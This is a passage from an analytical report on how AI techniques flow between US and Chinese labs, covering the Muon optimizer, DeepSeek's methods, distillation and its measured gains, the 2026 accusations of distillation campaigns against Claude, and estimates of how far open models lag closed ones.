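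Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, and Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. In the United States, Sirovatka and colleagues trained the Trinity models with it. They also added a normalization step to keep attention scores from growing too large, a problem with Muon that Moonshot's researchers had described. Thinking Machines used Muon for Inkling's large matrices. *Dion* (2025), which appeared two months after Moonshot's paper, proposes a related optimizer and examines Muon's computational overhead for a model as large as Meta's Llama 3 405B. In theory Muon adds only about 0.5% to the computation, but Moonshot's code made many chips repeat the same work.

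Nvidia has made Muon practical for other companies with large clusters by adding it to Megatron, its software for training large models. In a test with Kimi K2, each chip performed 1,029 trillion operations a second on the model itself under Muon, compared with 1,051 trillion under AdamW. If Muon saves anything close to what Moonshot found, this 2% slowdown is small by comparison. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in tests on two Nvidia Nemotron designs, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Unlike AdamW, Muon also kept improving when each training step covered more text.

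Muon is the best-documented case of a technique passing from the US to China and back, but the available documents do not show how much each later user owed to Moonshot. PyTorch's documentation offers Jordan's scaling rule and Moonshot's as separate options, with Jordan's as the default, so a lab could train with Muon without using anything that originated in China. The factor 0.2 × √max(A, B) in a lab's code would be evidence of Moonshot's influence, but a statement that the lab "uses Muon" would not be.

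### What Meta did after DeepSeek

Meta falls between these companies and the frontier labs because it has resources comparable to the frontier labs' but not the strongest models. On January 29, 2025, nine days after R1's release, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that DeepSeek had done a number of novel things "that we're still digesting" and that he hoped to implement some of them in Meta's technology (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). He did not name the techniques.

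Evidence of what followed comes mostly from leaks. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* described a planned model, codenamed Avocado, that Meta might keep closed. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that Meta was using outside models to train it, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*. If the sources are right, Meta used a Chinese open model in building its next flagship. It may have distilled Qwen, or it may have used Qwen only to filter data or grade answers. Two of the three named models are American, and none is from DeepSeek.

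Outsiders can conclude little from better results, as a later leak shows. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* relays a claim that Avocado's first stage of training was ten times as efficient as that of Maverick, a Llama 4 model. The explanation given was better data and unspecified technical changes. Some of those changes may have come from DeepSeek's papers, or none may have. Meta had also spent heavily on new researchers, who brought their own knowledge. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that their unit's first model was Muse Spark.

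### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most direct statement about a frontier lab's interest in DeepSeek's techniques. He wrote that Anthropic took notice of V3 when it appeared, and that the model contained genuine innovations, particularly in how it handled the key-value cache and used mixture of experts. He expected both US and Chinese labs to soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains to far more expensive models, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them".

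That condition matters because Amodei thought US labs had most of what they needed. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year. The leading US models were then roughly a year old, and he put V3 about a factor of two behind them in quality for the compute spent. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as those models, and its actual saving was no greater. Amodei concluded that US companies would soon reach similar costs, and that "they won't do this by copying DeepSeek".

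The trend supports a narrower conclusion than this. Two labs can become equally efficient through different techniques and still have something to learn from each other. Anthropic may have trained models as cheaply as DeepSeek did but had a worse method for shrinking the cache. Amodei also had a motive to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because his essay defends US chip export controls. His praise for V3's engineering is the more credible part of his account because it runs against that motive.

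Amodei was less impressed by R1, which he wrote essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether the large labs had already known the lesson of R1-Zero. It is hard to say whether Anthropic had, since it released its first reasoning model only after R1.

This report has no comparably specific statement from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the case that they use open releases rests on how large labs generally behave. Epoch AI observes that large labs still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller labs, most easily when those labs publish their models. It adds that frontier labs may prefer familiar methods, because an unproven method that fails wastes far more money in a very large training run than in a small one. An open release can ease that concern. For example, a frontier lab could have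 read about Muon in 2024, and Kimi K2 later showed that a variant of it worked in a model with a trillion parameters.

The frontier labs' silence is weak evidence either way about whether they use what open releases reveal. Cursor said nothing about Kimi until an outsider found the identifier, and a lab that borrows only a training method leaves no such trace. The leading labs do not publish the architectures of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot check whether those models use latent attention or were trained with GRPO or Muon.

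### Independent discovery

Even a published architecture would not show where an idea came from. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, trained a 405-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek trained R1 in much the same way. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a senior director at Ai2, called the two methods pretty much "identical" in Tech Brew's *Allen Institute says its open-source model can beat DeepSeek*. Ai2 had published its version of the method in late November 2024, about two months before R1.

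Hajishirzi said the idea was simple enough for Ai2 and DeepSeek to have found it independently, and did not claim that DeepSeek had copied Ai2, although the dates alone would suggest it. By then OpenAI's o1 had also shown the field roughly what approach to try. In the same interview, Hajishirzi said that a couple of Ai2's engineers were studying DeepSeek's papers to see which of its efficiency measures they could transfer to Ai2's models. A lab can therefore develop one of DeepSeek's methods independently and still try to copy others.

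Even Muon's well-documented history includes parallel discoveries. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers added weight decay to Muon at about the same time, and that two other groups had discussed similar problems with the scaling of its updates. When many people run into the same problem with an optimizer, several of them are likely to find the same solution.

Some kinds of evidence could tell the two apart.

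- **Dated internal records.** Experiment logs and code histories would show whether a lab was testing a technique before the open release or began the week after. A lab that had compared it with an existing method would also have a measurement of what it gained.
- **Arbitrary details.** Two teams may both decide to compress the key-value cache, but they are unlikely to write the same rule for splitting text, choose the same unexplained constants or make the same mistake. Trinity's borrowed text pattern would have given it away even if its developers had not cited DeepSeek.
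- **Timing of releases.** If a lab ships a large model with a new technique two weeks after a rival publishes it, the lab almost certainly had it already. A delay of six months is compatible with either story.
- **Testimony from staff.** Researchers who worked on a model know which papers they were reading. Their accounts are most useful when they name a technique and say what it replaced.

Falling prices are weak evidence of copying, because Amodei's trend implies that prices would fall without it. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are a better test because anyone can inspect their designs. Finding one of DeepSeek's more unusual design choices in them would be strong evidence of transfer. Failing to find any would be weak evidence about the flagship models, because a company has good reason to leave its best methods out of a model it gives away.

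## How open-weight labs learn from frontier labs

Developers of open-weight models learn from frontier labs by reading their papers and hiring their staff. They also reproduce results that a closed model has shown to be possible, and train their own models on a frontier model's outputs, which is called distillation. Most of the dispute between the US and China concerns distillation, because it requires using another company's product, often against its terms.

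### Published research and staff moves

DeepSeek built R1 largely on ideas that US companies had published. It trained the model with GRPO, a modification of the PPO algorithm that OpenAI researchers described in 2017. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper established the usual order of post-training, in which fine-tuning on examples comes before reinforcement learning. The same year, Google researchers showed that models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* cites all three papers. Two approaches that failed for DeepSeek, rewards for individual reasoning steps and a search modeled on AlphaGo, also drew on research from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

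Frontier labs now publish so little about training that a Chinese lab starting today would learn much less from their papers.

Researchers who change employers bring their knowledge with them, including tacit knowledge that papers leave out. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to Mistral as an example, but thinks that frontier labs probably have the best talent. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the US salaries are about twice as high. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions also tend to stay there. Chinese labs may therefore lose more knowledge through staff moves than they gain, though Epoch AI has no count of moves in each direction.

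### Replication after o1 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how to build it. By November, DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online, according to *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025). Alibaba released the weights of its reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, that month. DeepSeek released R1's weights on January 20, 2025, about four months after o1, and Moonshot published a paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but its figure for o1's compute is speculative.

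The time between two announcements can differ greatly from the time a lab needs to work out a method. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so competitors were further behind than the time between announcements. A lab can also understand a method well before it releases a product. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out after R1.

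Other labs knew that o1 worked, but not which method to use. Some academic groups that tried to reproduce it in late 2024 worked on tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations of an answer. DeepSeek succeeded with much simpler reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's paper also offers evidence that this method did not depend on o1's answers. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before o1, so the model could not have learned from o1's outputs. After DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, it scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba's own instruction-following version scored 4.6%. The 18.1% is far below R1's score, but it shows that a model can learn to reason better without training on a reasoning model's outputs.

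AlphaFold 2 is a clearer case of replication because academics built a similar program without access to the original. Google DeepMind presented its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a competition in predicting the shapes of proteins. Outsiders knew a few features of the design, such as its use of attention, but not the detailed architecture or the training methods. The academics' program, RoseTTAFold, appeared about seven months later, on the same day in July 2021 as DeepMind's full paper. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on the competition's proteins, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

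### From a teacher's answers to a trained student

In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "factor" a probability of 60% and "expand" 30%, the student learns that both are reasonable next words. A closed model's customers generally receive only the text, so a rival lab has to train its student on the words the teacher chose. This method, which most people now also call distillation, has five steps.

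1. The lab collects prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out.
3. The lab removes poor answers. It can compare a mathematical result with a known solution, or run a program to see whether it works.
4. The student receives each prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely.
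5. The lab can then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself.

For an answer of *T* tokens, the error that training reduces in step 4 is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student gives that token. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10%, the error for that token is −log(0.10) = 2.30. Raising the probability to 60% reduces the error to 0.51.

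This is the same calculation that developers use to train a base model on ordinary text. A 5,000-token answer gives the student 5,000 targets, one per token. GRPO gives only one reward for a whole answer, and no signal when every attempt at a problem fails. This difference probably explains much of why distillation is so cheap.

### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek measured the effect with R1 as the teacher and several smaller open models as students, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 32, 14, 7 and 1.5 billion parameters. It fine-tuned the students on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the students' scores on AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

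| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (no distillation from R1) | Secret | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

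The smallest student model beats GPT-4o, a much more capable general model, at both kinds of mathematics, but falls well behind it on GPQA, which requires knowledge of biology, physics and chemistry.

Scores on all three tests fall as the students get smaller. From R1 to the smallest student, they drop by 13 points on MATH, 38 on GPQA and 51 on AIME. The GPQA drop is worse than it looks because the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. R1 scores 46.5 points above that level and the smallest student only 8.8, or about a fifth of R1's margin. The 32-billion-parameter student keeps about four fifths of it.

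To test whether the 32-billion-parameter model needed a teacher, DeepSeek also trained another copy of the same base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That copy scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA. The distilled version did better on every test and led by 25.6 points on AIME. According to DeepSeek, this kind of reinforcement learning takes enormous computational power and may still not match distillation in a small model.

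Epoch AI describes these student models as having had access to R1's probabilities, but according to DeepSeek's paper, they were trained by ordinary fine-tuning on samples that R1 generated. The experiment is therefore a fairly good guide to what a lab can achieve using only a teacher's text. However, R1 displays its full reasoning, so the experiment overstates what a lab could achieve with a closed model whose provider hides the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

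How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that matching the Qwen students' MATH scores without distillation would take several orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, but matching their GPQA scores would take only several times more. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch leans weakly toward a several-fold saving, partly because of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving.

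### What distillation does not transfer

A distilled model can match the model it learned from on a test without matching its general ability. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be optimized for particular benchmarks. In a White House memorandum of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, similarly argues that such models can appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, as ASIS International reports. He adds that they do not reproduce the full capabilities of the US models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This concession is more credible because Kratsios had good reason to emphasize how much China was taking.

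Factual knowledge is especially hard to transfer to a small model. OpenAI's o1-mini scores 63.6% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 79.2% for the larger o1. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scores 7.0% against 47.0%. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1-mini, but Epoch AI treats the company's "mini" models as distilled and observes that they often do badly on tasks that require a lot of recall. A likely reason is that one method of solving equations works for many problems, while each fact about a minor historical figure has to be learned separately. A few billion tokens of worked mathematics contain very few such facts.

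The leading Chinese models are much larger than the Qwen students, so they can store far more knowledge. Even R1, released in January 2025, has about 21 times as many parameters as the largest Qwen student. The developer still has to supply that knowledge by training a strong base model on trillions of tokens, and a rival's answers cannot replace that training.

Imitation has another weakness when models work as agents. The student learns from the teacher's successful work, but in use it has to continue from its own mistakes. A student that chooses correctly 98% of the time but cannot recover from an error would finish only about 36% of 50-step tasks (0.98⁵⁰). Reinforcement learning lets the model practice in the situations it gets itself into, including bad ones, and learn how to recover. Epoch AI reports that Lambert likewise argues that reasoning across a range of environments typically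 requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation.

DeepSeek trained its student models by distillation alone to isolate its effect, and expected that adding reinforcement learning would improve them substantially. A lab that distills another lab's model therefore still needs simulated tasks, reliable ways to score them and enough chips to run millions of attempts. It also needs more than imitation to surpass the model it learns from. DeepSeek concluded that going further may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

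### How much data a lab needs

Distilling R1 took little data. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples, at about 5,000 tokens each, total 4 billion tokens. That is less than 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in the first stage of V3's training.

Anthropic's accusations against the Chinese developer MiniMax suggest a much larger amount. Epoch AI multiplies the alleged total of at least 10 million exchanges with Claude by Lambert's suggested figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 100 billion tokens. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

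The total depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. In a coding session, many of the tokens are files and earlier messages that Claude reads rather than new text it writes. If Claude wrote just 1,000 tokens in each exchange, the total would fall to 10 billion, still more than twice the R1 dataset. MiniMax would also have had to discard poor answers, so the number of useful tokens could be smaller still.

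### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made separate accusations within two weeks of each other. In a February 12 letter to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other US labs, according to Bloomberg in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI reported evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as quoted by Defense One (2026). It also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation. These passages do not include how much data DeepSeek obtained or what it gained from it.

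Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, all in violation of Anthropic's terms, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
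| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three labs, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for about four fifths. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

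Some of this was not distillation in the usual sense. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Labs can also use a frontier model to write practice tasks for their own models. In both cases the lab's model learns from its own attempts, while the frontier model grades the answers or sets the tasks. A small number of these exchanges could therefore matter more than their share of the total suggests.

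Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with "high confidence", using technical records and in some cases confirmation from other firms. It also says these labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. The records it describes are evidence of who sent the requests, but they cannot show how much the answers improved a Chinese model. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and R1's answers. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are, so it has an interest in concluding that the labs depend on US models.

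### Replies and later accusations

None of the companies accused in February immediately responded. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, according to The News. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also did not respond after Anthropic's post.

DeepSeek had earlier said in its R1 paper that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Any lab that trains on the recent web faces the same problem. DeepSeek's statement covers only the base model, so it does not rule out the use of a US model's answers in post-training.

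In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. In that article, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". By September, Anthropic was reporting five distillation campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba (Begeek, 2026, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*).

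In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In the Chinese government's first direct response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and called them a double standard because US companies distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a US company, had used Kimi K2.5 as a teacher, but did so lawfully, whereas Anthropic forbids the same use of Claude.

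The ministry also pointed to the extremely short interval between the release of US frontier models and Chinese ones, apparently as a sign that the Chinese companies had done their own work. This is weak evidence, because a lab can start collecting answers from a new teacher model on the day it becomes available, and fine-tuning a strong base model on a few billion tokens takes little time.

The US government's most detailed case also has problems. The NSA, CISA and FBI made it in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They list the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Both came out months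 after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for free under a permissive license.

Calling distillation "core" is probably too strong, because it does not supply a base model or explain the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 or Moonshot's work on Muon. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* gives a more plausible account, in which distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into one near the frontier.

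Outsiders have little independent evidence about whether labs train on each other's outputs. One method compares the words and phrases that different models overuse. Its results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give them. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

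### Countermeasures

After finding the campaigns, Anthropic improved its detection, tightened checks on some types of account and shared information with other labs and cloud providers. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. According to Fudan University, US labs coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

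The security agencies also advise US companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on those answers gains less. Software developers and researchers also send large numbers of similar requests, so companies could mistake these honest customers for distillers. The customers would then get worse answers and might not notice.

Congress and the White House have focused on identifying and punishing the companies responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. Kratsios's memorandum followed on April 23.

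Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to end it. The R1 experiment supports this view, because a lab that loses access to a teacher model after collecting a few billion good tokens may already have enough to train a capable student model. A frontier lab could prevent distillation more reliably by reserving its strongest models for itself or a few selected customers, but it would lose the revenue from its other customers.

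## Which side gains more when learning runs both ways

Chinese developers distill US models and US companies read Chinese papers, but the two sides may not benefit equally. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that such an exchange changes the competition only if it helps one side more than the other. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A better algorithm lets a lab get more out of its chips, but if both sides adopt it and benefit equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold, and it narrows only if the algorithm helps the labs with less compute more.

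### Shared and one-sided gains

A lab's effective compute depends on how many chips it has and how well it uses them:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Suppose a frontier lab has 10 units of physical compute, a poorer lab has 1, and both start with an efficiency of 1.

| What happens | Frontier lab | Poorer lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 10× |
| Both labs use a trick that doubles efficiency | 20 | 2 | 10× |
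| Only the poorer lab uses the trick | 10 | 2 | 5× |
| Only the frontier lab uses the trick | 20 | 1 | 20× |
| Distillation triples the poorer lab's efficiency | 10 | 3 | 3.3× |
| Distillation, and both labs use the trick | 20 | 6 | 3.3× |

When both labs use the trick, the difference between them grows from 9 units to 18. The ratio is a better guide to how far apart their models are, because each doubling of compute tends to improve a model by roughly the same amount.

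If a poorer lab invents the trick and keeps it secret, the gap falls from tenfold to fivefold. If it publishes the trick and the frontier lab adopts it, the gap returns to tenfold. Frontier labs publish little about training, so their own inventions can push the gap toward twentyfold until rivals work them out. The exchange therefore probably favors the frontier labs, considering techniques alone. Publishing doesn't set the poorer lab back in this race if the frontier lab already knew the trick, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether it did.

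Distillation favors the poorer lab, because a frontier lab has less to learn from a weaker model's answers. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

### Scarcity and scale

A poorer lab could also catch up by inventing faster than its rivals, and a shortage of chips gives it a reason to try. In testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, the China scholar Kyle Chan wrote that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs, "largely out of necessity". One of his examples is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking for four-bit weights, which need a quarter as much memory as 16-bit ones. Chan adds that US labs and chipmakers are working on the same thing.

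Epoch AI doubts that scarce compute makes labs more inventive overall. It credits OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, with modern transformer language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models. These are only a few famous cases, and Epoch AI concedes that the ideas may not have required much compute. Scarcity may instead steer research toward saving memory and chip time, as latent attention does, rather than toward new routes to higher capability, such as reasoning models.

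Recent evidence on efficiency is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison uses the developers' list prices, which may not reflect the cost of running the models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) finds that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, still reasons less efficiently than US models.

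Some techniques, but not all, also help a large lab more than a small one. Epoch AI's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with training compute. If a published trick tripled the frontier lab's efficiency but only doubled the poorer lab's, a tenfold gap would grow to fifteenfold, or 30 against 2. In DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning runs, large models improved much more than small ones. Muon's advantage, by contrast, shrank as models grew until Moonshot modified it.

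Large labs also have an advantage in testing. Most of an AI lab's compute goes to experiments, and a lab with ten times the compute can try ten times as many ideas at the same scale. Open releases save frontier labs some of that work. For example, Moonshot paid to test Muon in a large model, and any competitor could read that it had worked.

### How large the gain from distillation is

The threefold gain in the example represents Epoch AI's estimate of a "several-fold" gain, for which the evidence is thin. The savings from distilling R1 into Qwen models varied widely between tests, and distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training. Epoch AI also cites OpenAI's mini models, whose speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the full models. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

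The smaller model looks better in the votes than on tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini scores 145.6. That difference is more than half the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. OpenAI can also train a mini model on the larger model's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which an outside lab cannot see.

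Another way to check the estimate is to compare open and closed models with similar scores. Epoch AI's data include two useful pairs.

| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 28, 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

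R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 almost six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. General progress in the meantime explains some of the difference. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, progress accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the first pair and 1.9 in the second, which leaves a factor of about six unexplained in both.

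This is consistent with a several-fold gain from distillation, but also with better engineering, training aimed at the benchmarks, or errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The result also depends on which US model is compared. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Distillation cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

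CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains why nobody has measured the gain from distillation by training a Chinese model with and without the distilled data. Analysts have neither the base model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS also notes that distillation frees the Chinese lab's chips for other uses, because the teacher model generates the data on US infrastructure.

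CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not worthwhile. This is good reason to think that the gain is positive, but little evidence of how large it is. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost only $4 million, which a lab could justify without a threefold gain.

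### The measured lag

Capability lag reflects all of these influences. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind closed ones on the ECI. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for cybersecurity and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

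| Source | Date | Model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models | ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models | ECI | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary estimate | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
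| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open models | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Raschka's figure of 93 days for early December 2026 is newer than any of these and falls toward the lower end of the range.

CAISI estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves, giving more credit for difficult ones. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

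p = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability of success, which is 50% when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

Developers' own results suggest much shorter lags. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as US models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Part of the difference comes from tests that developers cannot easily train for. V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA Diamond, a public test, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the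 result, but it chose its tests in advance and reproduced a result DeepSeek had reported.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it two months behind at most. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

Kimi K3's standing against the leading models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web interfaces. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models in cybersecurity. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The ECI lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May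 2026, while AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the cybersecurity lag had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

All these figures count back to when a closed model first reached the open model's level. An open model can take longer than that to reach today's frontier. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure, but projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eleven months after its release.

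### Why a steady lag fits several explanations

A constant lag does not show that the two sides gain equally from each other. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year at both labs. The lag in months is then

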